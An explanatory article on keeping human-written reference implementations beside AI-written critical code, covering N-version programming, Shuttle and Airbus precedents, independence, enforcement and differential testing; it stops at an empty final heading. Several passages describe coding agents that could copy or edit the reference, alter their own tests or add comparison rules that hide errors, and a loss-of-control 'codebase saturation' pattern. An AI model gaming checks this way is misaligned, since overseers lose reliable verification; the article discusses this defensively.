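# Human-Only Reference Implementations Kept Beside AI-Written Critical Code

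## What a human-only reference implementation is and where the practice comes from

A human-only reference implementation is a working version of a critical piece of software that people write and maintain without AI, so that an organisation can compare another version with it. The other version, called the production version, is the one in actual use, and in the cases covered here AI has written all or most of it. Comparing it with the human version ("the reference" for short) exposes errors, because when the two give different results for the same input, either one of them is wrong or nobody has said clearly what the right result is. Writing the reference also lets people practise a skill they would otherwise seldom use. Comparing versions to find errors has a long history in spacecraft and airliners, where engineers have had different teams build the same function in the hope that the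 teams would not all make the same mistake.

### A small example

Suppose a bank has a function that decides whether to authorise a card payment. The specification, which states what the program must do, has one rule about spending, that a customer's payments in one day must not exceed 500 euros in total. An AI system writes the production version from this document. Two of the bank's engineers, who have not seen the AI's code, write the reference from the same document.

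A customer who has already spent 450 euros today tries to pay another 50. The total is exactly 500, which the rule allows. The reference authorises the payment, but the production version declines it because the AI's code checks whether the total is less than 500 instead of less than or equal to 500. Software engineers call the mistake in the code a fault, and the wrong result on a particular input a failure. This fault causes a failure only when the total is exactly 500, so it doesn't affect most customers on most days. A divergence is a case in which the two versions behave differently on the same input. Differential testing means running both versions on the same inputs, usually a great many, and examining every divergence.

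Someone still has to decide which output is correct, and the oracle is whatever they use to make that decision. For the 50-euro payment, the written rule is enough. Nobody can work out the answers for a million randomly generated payments by hand, so the reference becomes the oracle, though an imperfect one because its authors also make mistakes.

Now suppose the customer has spent 450 euros, received a refund of 100 at noon, and tries to pay 120. If refunds reduce the day's total, it comes to 470 and the payment should go through. Otherwise it comes to 570 and the payment should fail. The specification does not cover this case. If the AI and the engineers interpreted it differently, comparing their versions can reveal the gap in the specification, which is probably more useful to the bank than finding the slip with the inequality. But both may have ignored refunds when the bank meant them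 to count. Then both versions wrongly decline the payment, and nobody at the bank learns of the error until the customer complains. When both versions fail on the same input, it is called a coincident failure. Comparison cannot catch coincident failures in a yes-or-no function, because both versions must give the same wrong answer. If the function returns a number, the two versions might be wrong by different amounts, which comparison could detect.

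### How it differs from other checks

A code reviewer reads existing code and starts from the author's framing of the problem, so it is easy to approve a plausible line such as "total less than 500" without much thought. People writing a reference implementation should never see the production code, so they have to solve the problem themselves. They produce a program that gives an answer for any input.

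A test suite lists inputs with expected outputs worked out beforehand, so it catches the fault at 500 euros only if somebody listed that case. A reference implementation supplies expected outputs for cases nobody listed. A proof goes further than either because it covers every possible input, but it shows only that the program matches a formal statement, so it can succeed even if that statement leaves out refunds.

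### Two purposes that pull apart

An organisation that cares only about detecting errors will want a small reference that rarely changes. Each edit to the reference can introduce a fault, and each fault can lead someone to investigate a production version that was right. A short program that has not changed for three years, and has been compared with the production version on many millions of inputs, is a better standard for comparison than one rewritten last month. The bank's reference needs the authorisation rule, but it can leave out the screens and the logging, and it does not need to be fast.

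That same program is close to useless for keeping engineers in practice. Opening a 300-line function twice a year to adjust a limit is not the kind of work that made them good at programming. To maintain skill, the reference should be large enough to be difficult, it should change often, and the people working on it should include beginners, who are the most likely to introduce faults. The two aims can also require different code, because the logic where a wrong answer does the most damage, and where detection matters most, may be too simple to give engineers practice at writing difficult code.

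An organisation could try to serve both purposes by freezing one reference for comparison and having people write a fresh one from the specification every year or two, at roughly the cost of two references. Otherwise it has to decide which purpose comes first. The older precedents offer little guidance here because their engineers were concerned only with errors. People wrote all the software then, so nobody needed a special arrangement to maintain their ability to write it.

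### N-version programming

The general form of the idea dates from the late 1970s, when Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis proposed N-version programming. Hardware engineers already guarded against broken components by running several copies of a circuit and taking a vote. Running copies of a program doesn't protect against a fault in the program, because every copy contains it. Chen and Avizienis therefore called for several independent teams to write their own versions from the same requirements document (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). All the versions run in parallel on each input, and the system uses the majority result when they disagree.

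The attraction lies in the arithmetic. Suppose that each of three versions fails on a given input with probability *p*, and that the failures are independent of one another. The majority is wrong only if at least two versions fail, which for a yes-or-no decision happens with probability

3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ = 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, a majority vote among them fails on about three in a million. Adding more versions rapidly lowers the failure rate further. These calculations assume that the versions fail independently, but the Knight-Leveson experiment of 1986 tested that assumption with 27 programmers and found that it did not hold.

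A reference kept beside a production version is the case of N = 2. If the two versions diverge, something is wrong, but a vote cannot determine which version is at fault because there is no majority, so somebody has to investigate.

### The Space Shuttle's backup flight software

The Shuttle is probably the best-documented case of a second, separately written version of critical software. Four identical computers ran the same primary flight software, written by IBM, and voted among themselves. This protected the crew if one computer failed, and then if another did, but not against a software fault, which would have affected all four at once. According to Edward Chevers, a NASA engineer (in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes*), an outside review panel considered this an unnecessary risk, partly because the scheme for synchronising the computers was complex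 and partly because the pilots had no direct manual control to fall back on.

A companion paper by Terry Humphrey and Charles Price, *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, describes NASA's three options. NASA could build more safeguards into the primary software, but the designers felt they were already doing everything practical there. It could have a completely isolated team rewrite all of the software, but it judged that this would be too expensive and would include many functions a backup did not need. It chose the third option, a reduced version written by what Humphrey and Price call a "semi-isolated" set of programmers, meaning they worked for a different contractor in a different place. The backup went into a fifth computer.

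The two papers differ on who wrote the first backup, for the approach and landing tests. Chevers names Rockwell, the company that built the orbiter, while Humphrey and Price name Draper Laboratories. According to Chevers, Draper programmed guidance, navigation and control in the backup for the orbital flights, the software firm Intermetrics programmed systems management and the sequencing of events, and Rockwell wrote the operating system and the displays and put the parts together.

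The first backup took up about 12,000 words of computer memory, about 6,000 of them for flight control. The team kept the program simple and tested it in every way they could think of. They rejected changes that merely made the code shorter or faster; anyone proposing a change had to show that it was required and would bring a significant improvement. A small, stable reference like this is well suited to detection. But the backup also had to navigate for orbital flight, and it grew to almost 100,000 words, compared with more than 400,000 for the primary software.

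The backup received the same sensor data as the primary computers and tracked the vehicle's position, but it had no vote. The designers let no software-generated data pass from it to the primary system, so that a fault in the backup could not spread. If the primary software went wrong, the astronauts had to notice and switch control to the backup themselves.

On 10 April 1981, about 20 minutes before the first scheduled launch, the crew and technicians tried to start the backup software alongside the primary and could not, as NASA's Jack Garman described in an article excerpted by the NASA Office of Logic Design. Suspicion first fell on the backup, but the cause was a timing error in the primary system. The backup had exposed a fault in the primary, and the launch was postponed, although Chevers reports that later analysis showed the mission could have flown safely with the error.

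Chevers also records a failure of the method. To save money, the backup's testers were told to reuse whatever data they could from the primary system's tests. In one test case the two systems matched very closely, and both were wrong. The error would not have had a major effect on a flight, but it led the backup team to do some of its own analysis afterwards. Although the programmers had worked separately, the testers' reuse of data was enough to undo that separation in this case.

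It is hard to say how much the Shuttle proves. When Chevers wrote, after the first orbital flights, no crew had ever needed to engage the backup, so confidence in it rested on tests. NASA had planned to drop the backup after the test flights but kept it because it expected many more changes to the primary software, and therefore more hidden faults. That reason also bears on AI-written code. Humphrey and Price describe how error reports rose and fell with the volume of changes, and tailed off only gradually even in quiet periods.

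### Dissimilar computers at Airbus

Airbus also guarded against shared faults in the A320, which entered service in 1988. The A320's computers move the control surfaces on electrical signals from the pilots, and the designers wanted the complete loss of that system to be extremely improbable. They used two types of computer, one made by Thomson-CSF to control the elevators and ailerons, and the other made by SFENA and Aerospatiale to control the spoilers and elevators (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001, *Electrical Flight Controls, From Airbus A320/330/340 to Future Military Transport Aircraft*). The two types have different microprocessors and functional specifications. Each computer also has two channels with their own software, one to command the control surfaces and one to monitor the first. The system therefore has four software packages, although one would have been enough to perform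 its functions.

If the results of a computer's two channels differ by more than a set threshold for long enough to rule out a momentary glitch, the computer cuts its own outputs and the next one in order of priority takes over. This involves no voting and no decision by the pilots. The threshold had to be loose enough that small sensor errors would not disconnect healthy computers, but tight enough to limit the errors the airframe has to tolerate.

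This design differs most from a human-only reference in its specifications. In the payment example, both versions came from one document, so a gap in it could mislead both authors. Airbus gave its two types of computer different documents and deliberately made the secondary computers simpler. Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris argue in *Airbus Fly-by-Wire* that the secondary computers are more robust because they have fewer functions. They also report that, since the A340-600, automatic tools have generated much of the code in both types directly from the specifications, with different tools for each type on the A380. By then, much of the human diversity at Airbus came from deciding what the program should do, and less came from writing the code.

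Traverse and his co-authors consider the dissimilarity "fully justified" by experience in service, and cite two cases. On one A320 flight, the air conditioning failed and both computers of one type overheated, because a batch of them contained a component that did not meet its temperature specification. On one A340 flight, an unusual failure of a single component temporarily disabled all three primary computers. In both cases the other type of computer took over. These cases are good arguments for different hardware, but neither involved a software mistake, so they are weak evidence that separately written programs catch each other's faults.

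### Why the question arises now

For most of the history of software, an organisation that wanted a human-written version of its code already had one. That is changing quickly at the companies that build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's leadership put the share above 90% when scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. By October, when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, the reported figure was 90% (Ducellier, 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*).

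The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output per engineer was level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when the models began to work on their own for longer stretches. Lines of code are a poor measure of useful work, and Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. The volume still matters here because someone or something has to check all of the code. If faults increase with the volume of change, as they did at NASA, there are also more of them to find.

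AI now does much of the checking too. An automated Claude reviewer reads every proposed change to Anthropic's codebase. The company looked back at the bugs that had caused incidents on claude.ai and estimates that this reviewer would have stopped about one in three of them. But closely related models are writing and reviewing the code, and they may well miss the same bugs. A human version needs to have different errors from the AI's, but not necessarily fewer, so it can be useful even if the AI is the better programmer. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is already about as good as their own, and the company expects it to be better within the year.

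The goal of preserving people's coding skills clearly comes from the same document, where one employee says "it's now been ~5 months since I last wrote any code myself." Anthropic expects that once AI writes code as well as people do, people will stop writing code and only review the AI's.

No organisation appears to have published a policy of keeping a second version of chosen critical logic that people write and maintain without AI, though some may do this privately. The closest published cases each lack part of the practice. The developers of the Ladybird web browser checked an AI-assisted translation of existing code against the human-written original, which already existed. In *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026) paired AI-written programs with programs that people had submitted to an online programming contest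 site years before AI could have helped them. This is close to comparing AI-written code with a human-only reference, but the programs solve three short puzzles and nobody has to maintain them.

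## How the human version is kept independent of the AI version

Ladybird's second version was a translation of the first, while Almeida and colleagues paired human and AI programs written separately from the same problem statement. This difference affects which errors a comparison can find, because an author can pick up mistakes from anything they read while writing.

### Translating, writing separately and rewriting

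When an AI translates human code, the code serves as the specification, so a translation that matches the original on every input repeats all of its errors. Suppose the bank's engineers wrote the authorisation function years ago and typed "less than 500" by mistake. A faithful translation contains the same comparison, so both versions decline a customer whose total is exactly 500, and differential testing finds nothing. Differential testing mostly finds places where the translation departs from the original, such as a sum that rounds differently in the new language. The AI may occasionally correct an old fault without mentioning it, and that will also appear as a divergence.

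Writing both versions separately from one specification can reveal slips in either version, as well as one author's misreading of the specification, such as a wrong guess about whether refunds count. It does not reveal a misreading that both authors share. Separate authorship alone does not establish how often people and models make the same mistake, so researchers have to measure it.

Many organisations will already be running the AI's version when they decide they want a reference. The value of a reference written this late depends on what the engineers work from. If they read the AI's code and write their own version of it, they will tend to copy its faults, though a careful programmer may notice some. If they work from the original requirements and never open the AI's code, their version will be nearly as independent as if they had written it first. This isn't possible if the requirements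 survive only as prompts, or as documentation that the AI wrote from its own code.

In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) needed AI programs that did the same job as existing human-written files without copying them. They had one model summarise each file as a specification and another write a program from the summary alone, because a model that sees the original tends to rewrite it. A bank could adapt this procedure by having one person describe the AI's code and others write the reference version from the description. This would keep the structure of the AI's code out of the reference, but not its behaviour. If the AI's code wrongly ignores refunds, an accurate description will include that error, so somebody who knows what the bank wants has to correct the description before anyone writes from it.

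### How independence is lost

Autocompletion is probably the easiest way to lose independence by accident. An engineer types the start of a condition, the editor suggests the rest, and the engineer accepts it. If the suggestion comes from the model that wrote the production version, or from one trained on much the same code, the two versions are no longer independent on that line. One line is enough to matter, since the bank's fault at 500 euros is a single missing equals sign.

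The human code can also influence the AI version. Language models learn from public code, so a model may have learned the faults of a published reference. Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, tested how readily models reproduce known faults. They took 546 faults from Defects4J, a standard collection of real faults from open-source Java projects, choosing those that developers had fixed by changing existing lines. For each fault, they gave the model all the code before the faulty line and asked it to continue. They then scored how similar the text of its first line was to the original faulty line and to the corrected one. In one case, a program needed one iterator from an object p1 and another from p2, but had taken both from p1. GPT-3.5 repeated the fault, although the developers had long since corrected it.

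| Model | Exactly the corrected line | Exactly the faulty line | Exact copies as a share of all faulty completions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 151 | 152 | 82.6% |
| GPT-3.5 | 125 | 91 | 51.1% |
| GPT-4 | 67 | 59 | 38.3% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 57 | 42 | 28.6% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 31 | 27 | 23.5% |
| CodeGEN-350M | 30 | 26 | 17.9% |
| Gemma-7B | 34 | 18 | 15.0% |

The counts are out of 546, and a completion is faulty if it resembled the faulty line more than the corrected one. The abstract gives an average of 44.44% for the last column, but the pooled counts for the seven models give about 40%. On comparable lines with no history of faults, mostly from the same files, GPT-4 produced exactly the right text 29.85% of the time, compared with 12.27% on the fault-prone lines. Guo and colleagues also had each model write several completions, then chose among them by majority, by asking the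 model, or with a separately trained classifier. None of these methods significantly reduced the errors.

Guo and colleagues attribute the exact copies to memorisation. That is plausible for GPT-4o, which reproduced the corrected line about as often as the faulty one, as if it had seen both. But the lines are short, and a model may make the same easy mistake as a programmer without having seen it. Either way, the two versions being compared contain the same fault. The explanation matters more for the remedy, because keeping the reference private protects against memorisation but not against mistakes that are easy to make.

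These figures are out of date. All seven models came out in 2024 or earlier, and they completed one line without seeing the rest of the file, whereas current agents can run their code and read the tests. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with current models. The closest newer work, by Almeida and colleagues, used models as recent as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it looked at whether human and AI programs fail on the same inputs, not at copied lines. Their human programs were written without any AI influence, but they acknowledge that human code influenced the AI programs, because the models learned from large amounts of it.

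A coding agent with access to the whole repository will read whatever seems relevant, which can include the reference even if the model never trained on it. An agent told to make the comparison pass could copy the reference's logic, and agreement between the versions would then not be evidence that the AI version is correct. Write access to the reference is worse. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) points out that coding agents, unlike compilers, "may modify their own tests", and an agent that can edit the reference could likewise change it to match its own code.

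AI-written specifications and tests are harder to keep out, because they accumulate in the course of normal work. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), a team that includes researchers at the University of Oxford and the organisation SaferAI, modelled an AI company that uses a coding agent on its own software. One of their methods was functional resonance analysis, which examines how ordinary variation in each step of the work can add up to a bad outcome even though no step has failed. They used it to identify a pattern they call "codebase saturation". The agent writes code and an explanation of it, a developer submits both, the company merges them, and the agent reads the result as background for its next task. After some months, the tests, the documentation and people's sense of what normal code looks like all reflect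 the agent's judgement, so any systematic bias the agent has is also present in the checks that should catch it.

At the bank, the AI could write "less than 500", then a test that expects the payment at exactly 500 to fail, then documentation stating that the limit applies once the total reaches 500. An engineer who wrote the reference from that documentation, without seeing the code, would reproduce the fault, and the reference would then agree with the code, the test and the documentation.

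Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents and also had a language model suggest candidate patterns. They say they have not confirmed that any of their patterns occurs in practice. Their analysis is therefore an argument about what could happen, although each step in the loop is already routine wherever agents write tests and documentation.

Peter Maydell, a developer of QEMU (a program that imitates one kind of computer on another), raised a similar worry in May 2026 about a proposal to let AI write some of the project's documentation. In reply to Bonzini (2026), Maydell wrote that comments and the documentation in *docs/devel* are ideally "a record of what we intended the behaviour to be", and that text an AI generates from the code no longer records that. A reference needs this record of intentions, so people have to write its specification and tests as well as its code.

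Reading the AI's version can also do harm when people don't intend to copy it. Carlucci and colleagues describe "rationale-anchored review", in which the reviewer gets the agent's explanation together with its code, and ends up checking whether the code matches the explanation instead of whether it does what the company needs. They argue that this happens even to careful reviewers with plenty of time. If they are right, people writing a reference should avoid the AI's commit messages and design notes as well as its code. That is awkward in practice, because the people who know payment authorisation best are probably the same people the bank wants reviewing the AI's changes to it.

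Finally, a reference implementation includes any AI-written code in the libraries it uses. Libreboot, a free replacement for the firmware that starts a computer, banned all AI-generated code until November 2026. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that the project dropped the ban largely because it incorporates coreboot, which accepts AI contributions. Libreboot did not have the resources to maintain the large modified copies of other people's software that removing every such change would have required. The founder now plans to adopt some coreboot work without knowing whether AI helped write it. Gentoo, a Linux distribution, avoided the problem by exempting outside software from its ban.

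A human-only reference can be much smaller than Libreboot, so it may need few libraries. For catching errors, only the libraries that both versions use are a concern. If the reference and the production version call the same library to decide when a day begins, a fault in that library can cause the same error in both, no matter who wrote the library.

### Enforcing a human-only rule

The cues that once helped people tell from finished code whether a person wrote it are fading. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, says one reason for the rules in the Rust programming language's main repository is that polished work no longer indicates effort and understanding. Bennée (2026), in *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age*, writes that QEMU's maintainers find worthless AI-written bug reports harder to identify as the reports become more plausible.

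Automatic detectors do better than chance on some code. The one that Xu and colleagues built uses two adapted copies of the same language model, one trained on AI-written files and the other on human-written files. For each token (a word or symbol in the code) it calculates

*s* = log *p*(token | AI-trained copy) − log *p*(token | human-trained copy),

so a positive score means that the AI-trained copy found the token more predictable. Further models combine the scores by line, by block and by file. With the threshold set so that 1% of purely human files raise a false alarm, the best version caught 48.4% of the files that AI had written or altered, averaged over six kinds of AI involvement. Suppose an organisation scans 1,000 files, 20 of which contain AI code. At those rates it will flag about 10 of the 20, along with about 10 innocent ones.

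AI-code detectors are least reliable on human files that AI has partly edited, which is where a human-only reference most needs them. Xu and colleagues measured how well detectors rank AI files above human ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The strongest rival detector they trained scored about 0.95 on files that AI had written from scratch, but only 0.647 on human files that AI had refactored and 0.565 on human files where AI had filled in gaps. A short AI passage barely changes the file's average, and a model that writes inside human code also copies the surrounding names and layout. Accepted autocompletions are hard to detect for both reasons. Detectors also struggle with code that differs from their training data. On such code in *AICD Bench* (2026), a test with two million samples from 77 models, the best detector did worse than random guessing.

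Most projects that restrict AI depend on contributors to tell the truth about using it. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies from popular open-source projects. Of these, 14.9% forbid AI in code contributions and 48.8% require contributors to disclose it. The most common countermeasures against poor AI submissions are closing them aggressively and banning the people who send them, but both happen only after somebody becomes suspicious.

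The bans themselves vary a good deal, partly because projects adopted them for different reasons:

- Gentoo's council voted in April 2024 to forbid any contribution made with the help of AI language tools, citing copyright, ethics and quality (Gentoo's *AI policy* (2024)).
- The operating system NetBSD presumes AI-generated code to be "tainted", a term it uses for code with doubtful licensing. Under the rule it added in May 2024, developers need written approval from the project's core group to commit such code (NetBSD's *Adds the current policy on LLM generated code to the website* (2024)).
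- QEMU declines any contribution that it knows or suspects to contain AI output, because the copyright status of such output is unsettled. QEMU's *Code provenance* still lets contributors use AI to research algorithms or to debug, provided that none of the output ends up in the contribution.
- The programming language Zig goes furthest. Zig's *Code of Conduct* rules out AI-written code and prose, paraphrases of AI output, sharing the results of brainstorming with AI, and using AI to find bugs.

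The QEMU and Zig bans were both still in force on 12 October 2026, when the catalogue Open Source Says No last checked them.

Only Zig's rule comes close to giving a reference the independence it needs. Under QEMU's policy, an engineer could ask a chatbot how daily spending limits usually treat refunds, then write every line by hand. The code would comply, but it might still contain the AI's interpretation of the specification. AI bug-finding has a similar effect, because engineers who fix whatever an AI flags will gradually move the reference towards the AI's interpretation.

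Bonzini's proposal, which QEMU does not appear to have adopted, would have barred AI from writing core code without a maintainer's agreement, but allowed it to write tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. That makes sense if the worry is copyright, since a project can easily throw away a test. A reference implementation needs nearly the opposite rule, because AI-written tests and documentation can mislead everyone who later relies on them.

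Signed statements are the easiest form of enforcement to set up. QEMU requires a "Signed-off-by" line with the contributor's name on every change, and the maintainer who accepts the change checks for that line and adds another. The signature refers to the Developer's Certificate of Origin, a short text that many open-source projects use. But the certificate concerns the legal right to submit the code, and it covers work created "in whole or in part" by the signer, so it does not establish that a person wrote all of it. A bank would need its own wording, in which the author could declare that no AI helped with the code, the specification or the tests, and that they had not read the production version. This would make a named person answerable, but somebody would still have to detect a false declaration. According to the website devtake, an Nvidia engineer's AI-written patch got into version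 6.15 of the Linux kernel before anyone disclosed that AI had written it.

An employer can restrict AI use more tightly than a volunteer project can, because it owns the computers. AI Contribution Policies' *Human Responsible* (2026), a policy template for open-source projects, explicitly does not restrict what contributors run on their own machines. A bank could give the reference team machines that cannot connect to AI services and an editor with AI completion switched off. It could also keep a full edit history, which would show if someone pasted in a finished function. It could not stop someone from consulting an AI on a phone. No organisation seems to have published results from a setup like this, so any estimate of its effectiveness is a guess.

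Separate repositories and teams deal with the routes that a machine policy misses. The reference can live in a repository that the coding agents have no credentials for, and the people who write it can lack access to the production code. Zig offers a partial example. According to Willison (2026), the developers of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, use AI heavily and have their own modified copy of the Zig compiler. The original compiler is under a human-only rule, and it stays human-written because the AI-assisted changes go into Bun's copy. The two would make a poor pair for comparison, though, because the copy began as the same code and has the same faults wherever neither side has changed it.

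Separation also has to cover testing, as NASA learned when the Shuttle backup's testers reused the primary system's data. It is hard to maintain because whoever investigates a divergence has to read both versions. That person should not go back to writing the reference, so a team of three or four loses one of its few writers.

Exceptions will be tempting when a deadline is close or the one engineer who has never seen the AI's code is on holiday. Carlucci and colleagues expect permission exceptions to pile up this way, each reasonable when granted. Maydell objected to the part of the QEMU proposal that let individual maintainers waive the rule for core code, and argued that the whole project should keep to the rule if it wanted to limit the damage. A bank also has to decide who may grant exceptions, and it should at least record each one, because a year later a line that an AI helped write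 looks like any other.

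## How the two versions are run and compared

Once the bank has two versions of its authorisation function, it needs a routine for running them on the same inputs and detecting when their outputs differ. This is easy for a single payment but harder for millions, because outputs can differ for harmless reasons and can match even when one program contains an error.

### The comparison loop

Differential testing repeats the same steps, usually many thousands of times:

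1. Choose an input. For the bank, this is a customer's payments and refunds so far today, together with the new payment. It can come from a generator, from stored records or from live traffic.
2. Run both versions on it from the same starting state.
3. Normalise the outputs, which means removing differences that do not matter. If one version returns the word "declined" and the other returns a numeric code, a few lines of code translate both into the same form.
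4. Test the normalised outputs for equality.
5. If they differ, reduce the input to the smallest one that still produces the difference.
6. Record the reduced input, both outputs, and which release of each program produced them.

Every normalisation rule can hide a real error. If the bank sorts both versions' transaction lists before comparing them, it won't notice when the production version puts transactions in the wrong order. People should write these rules, because an AI agent trying to make the comparison pass could add a rule that hides an error instead of correcting the code.

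Reducing failing cases to smaller ones saves the most human time. If the two versions give different results for a customer with 40 transactions in one day, a reduction program deletes half of the transactions and runs both versions again. If the results still differ, it keeps the shorter history. Otherwise, it restores the deleted transactions and tries deleting others. It may end with one purchase of 450 euros and a new payment of 50, which almost directly identifies the faulty inequality. A thousand divergences may also shrink to the same small case, leaving an engineer with one fault to investigate.

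### Offline comparison

The simplest arrangement is to run the loop on test machines, away from customers. The inputs can come from a fuzzer, a program that generates many varied inputs. Dristi and Dwyer (2026) used this method in *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings* to find out how often AI changes a program's behaviour when asked only to improve its code.

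Dristi and Dwyer took 364 Python problems with existing solutions from three standard collections. Six models rewrote each solution twice, once to make it faster and once to make it simpler, with instructions to return the program unchanged if they could not rewrite it safely. Of the 4,368 rewrites, 3,538 remained after Dristi and Dwyer removed those that did not compile or timed out. Their fuzzer generated 2,000 inputs for each single function and 1,000 for each complete program. A rewrite counted as non-equivalent if even one output differed from the original's.

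| Collection | Existing tests per problem | Rewrites analysed | Non-equivalent | Non-equivalent but passed all existing tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 1,507 | 333 (22.1%) | 69 |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 766 | 194 (25.3%) | 42 |
| APPS | 21.2 | 1,265 | 406 (32.1%) | 91 |

The share of non-equivalent rewrites ranged from 18.6% for GPT-4o to 35.1% for Codestral. These rates are weak evidence about current agents, since the newest of the six models dates from late 2025 and each had a single attempt. Of the 933 non-equivalent rewrites, 202 (about 22%) passed every test that came with the problem, and this weakness in the tests is more likely to persist. APPS has seven times as many tests per problem as MBPP, yet its tests missed a slightly larger share, perhaps because many of them run the same paths through the code.

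Engineers usually compare two versions of a large program piece by piece. *Migrating a Legacy Scientific Application with an AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an agent translated the climate model NICAM from Fortran to C++. The team saved the inputs and outputs of individual routines from a run of the Fortran model, fed the same inputs to the translated routines, and compared the results. After each new piece passed, the agent reran all the earlier tests. Short runs of the whole model, 30 or 60 time steps long, tested whether the pieces worked together. Comparing individual routines shows which one is at fault, but it only works if both programs consist of the same routines, which is seldom true of two versions written separately from a specification.

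Offline comparison misses whatever the test inputs leave out, and real data contains cases that few people would think to generate. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI* (Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues, 2026), a field report from OpenAI, describes eight projects in which scientists used coding agents to repair, speed up or rewrite research software. Most of the teams checked the AI's work against older code. This resembles using a human-only reference, except that the older code already existed and the teams generally meant to improve or replace it. One project, RustQC, replaced 15 quality-control tools for genetic sequencing with a single program. The initial work took days, and matching the old tools' output took another month. Small test files were not enough, because many unusual cases appeared only in large real datasets.

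### How many inputs are enough

Suppose that the two versions diverge on a fraction *d* of inputs. One randomly chosen input misses the divergence with probability 1 − *d*, and *n* independent inputs all miss it with probability

(1 − *d*)ⁿ.

If the two versions diverge on a fraction *d* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent random tests all miss the divergence is (1 − *d*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, this has to fall to 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *d*), or about 3/*d* for small *d*. A divergence that affects one input in a thousand therefore takes about 3,000 tests to find, and one that affects one in a million takes about three million. For a 99% chance, *n* is about 4.6/*d*.

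By the same formula, if *n* random tests find no divergence, the bank can be 95% confident that *d* is below about 3/*n*. A rewrite that passed all 1,000 of Dristi and Dwyer's inputs could still be wrong on 0.3% of similar inputs. If the 21 tests for a typical APPS problem were random, they would reliably find only differences that affect more than about 13% of inputs.

At the bank, if a generator picks totals evenly between 1 cent and 1,000 euros, one total in 100,000 is exactly 500, so finding the faulty inequality takes about 300,000 tests, which is manageable for a short function. But anyone who reads the rule would try 499.99, 500.00 and 500.01, and find the fault on the second attempt. It makes sense to choose such boundary cases by hand and use random inputs to find faults nobody thought of.

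The fraction *d* depends on where the inputs come from. Real customers like round numbers, so exactly 500 probably comes up more often in live traffic than in the generator's output. If the generator never produces a refund, *d* is zero for any disagreement about refunds, and no number of tests will expose it. The formula also assumes independent inputs, so a million payments by the same hundred customers are weaker evidence than a million payments by different people.

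### Shadow running

In shadow running, a second version receives live inputs, and its outputs are compared with the first version's but not used. GitHub's *Scientist* (2015) introduced a library for this in the programming language Ruby. GitHub, which hosts software projects, needed to replace the code that controls access to them, and argued that tests alone could not show that the new code matched the old. After years of use, stored data contains errors, and users come to rely on how the old program handles them.

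A programmer using Scientist marks the old code as the "control" and the new code as the "candidate". On each call, the library runs both in random order, compares the results, and records any difference together with the running times. The user always receives the control's result, and if the candidate crashes, the library records the crash and carries on. The programmer can choose what percentage of calls to compare.

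GitHub's *Move Fast and Fix Things* describes using the library to replace the code that merges two sets of changes to a project. The team started with 1% of requests. Most mismatches came from the old code running out of time. Others came from differing timestamps, which the team soon fixed. As the team increased the percentage, rarer cases appeared. In one, the old code treated a file with exactly 768 conflicts as cleanly merged. It returned the number of conflicts as an exit code, of which the shell keeps only the lowest eight bits. Since 768 is three times 256, the result was zero, which signals a clean merge.

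Probably nobody would have written a test with 768 conflicts. The new code handled the case correctly, so the comparison had exposed a fault in the older version that everyone trusted. It also exposed a missing step in the new code. After four days of fixes, the team compared every request for 24 hours without a mismatch, then switched to the new code.

Sampling reduces the computation needed for shadow running, but it also delays the discovery of divergences. At 1% of requests, the bank would need about 300 million payments for a 95% chance of seeing a divergence that affects one in a million. Combining sampling with offline tests helps. For a later change to its merging code, GitHub (2023) first tried the new version offline on every open proposal in its own main project. It then ran more than 730,000 shadow comparisons on 0.5% of users, which gave it a 95% chance of seeing any divergence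 that affects more than about four operations in a million.

The security company Reco used shadow running on AI-written code. Its systems evaluate expressions in JSONata, a language for querying data, and relied on the reference implementation in JavaScript. Barak (2026) reports in *We Rewrote JSONata with AI in a Day, Saved $500K/Year* that AI wrote a 13,000-line replacement in about seven hours, and that it passed all 1,778 test cases taken from the reference implementation's test suite. Reco then ran the replacement in shadow on billions of events while its systems continued to use the JavaScript results. Engineers still found edge cases to fix, as well as places where the reference did not follow its own specification. They promoted the new version after three consecutive days with no mismatches.

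GitHub and Reco both used the results of the older, trusted version while the new one ran in shadow. A bank with a human-only reference would do the opposite and use the results of the AI-written version. By the time the comparison shows a divergence, the customer may already have received a wrong result. The bank can stop the error from spreading, but it can prevent the first case only by holding each payment until both versions have finished, which makes every payment take as long as the slower version.

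Running two programs also takes more computing time. GitHub advises running each experiment only for as long as it takes to gain confidence, which doesn't suit a reference that an organisation means to keep for years. According to the Scientist instructions that Debian distributes, the library does not protect users from a candidate that takes too long. The bank could avoid both problems by storing a sample of the day's inputs and outputs and checking them against the reference overnight. It would learn of errors some hours later, but no customer would have to wait for the reference to run.

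### Time, randomness and side effects

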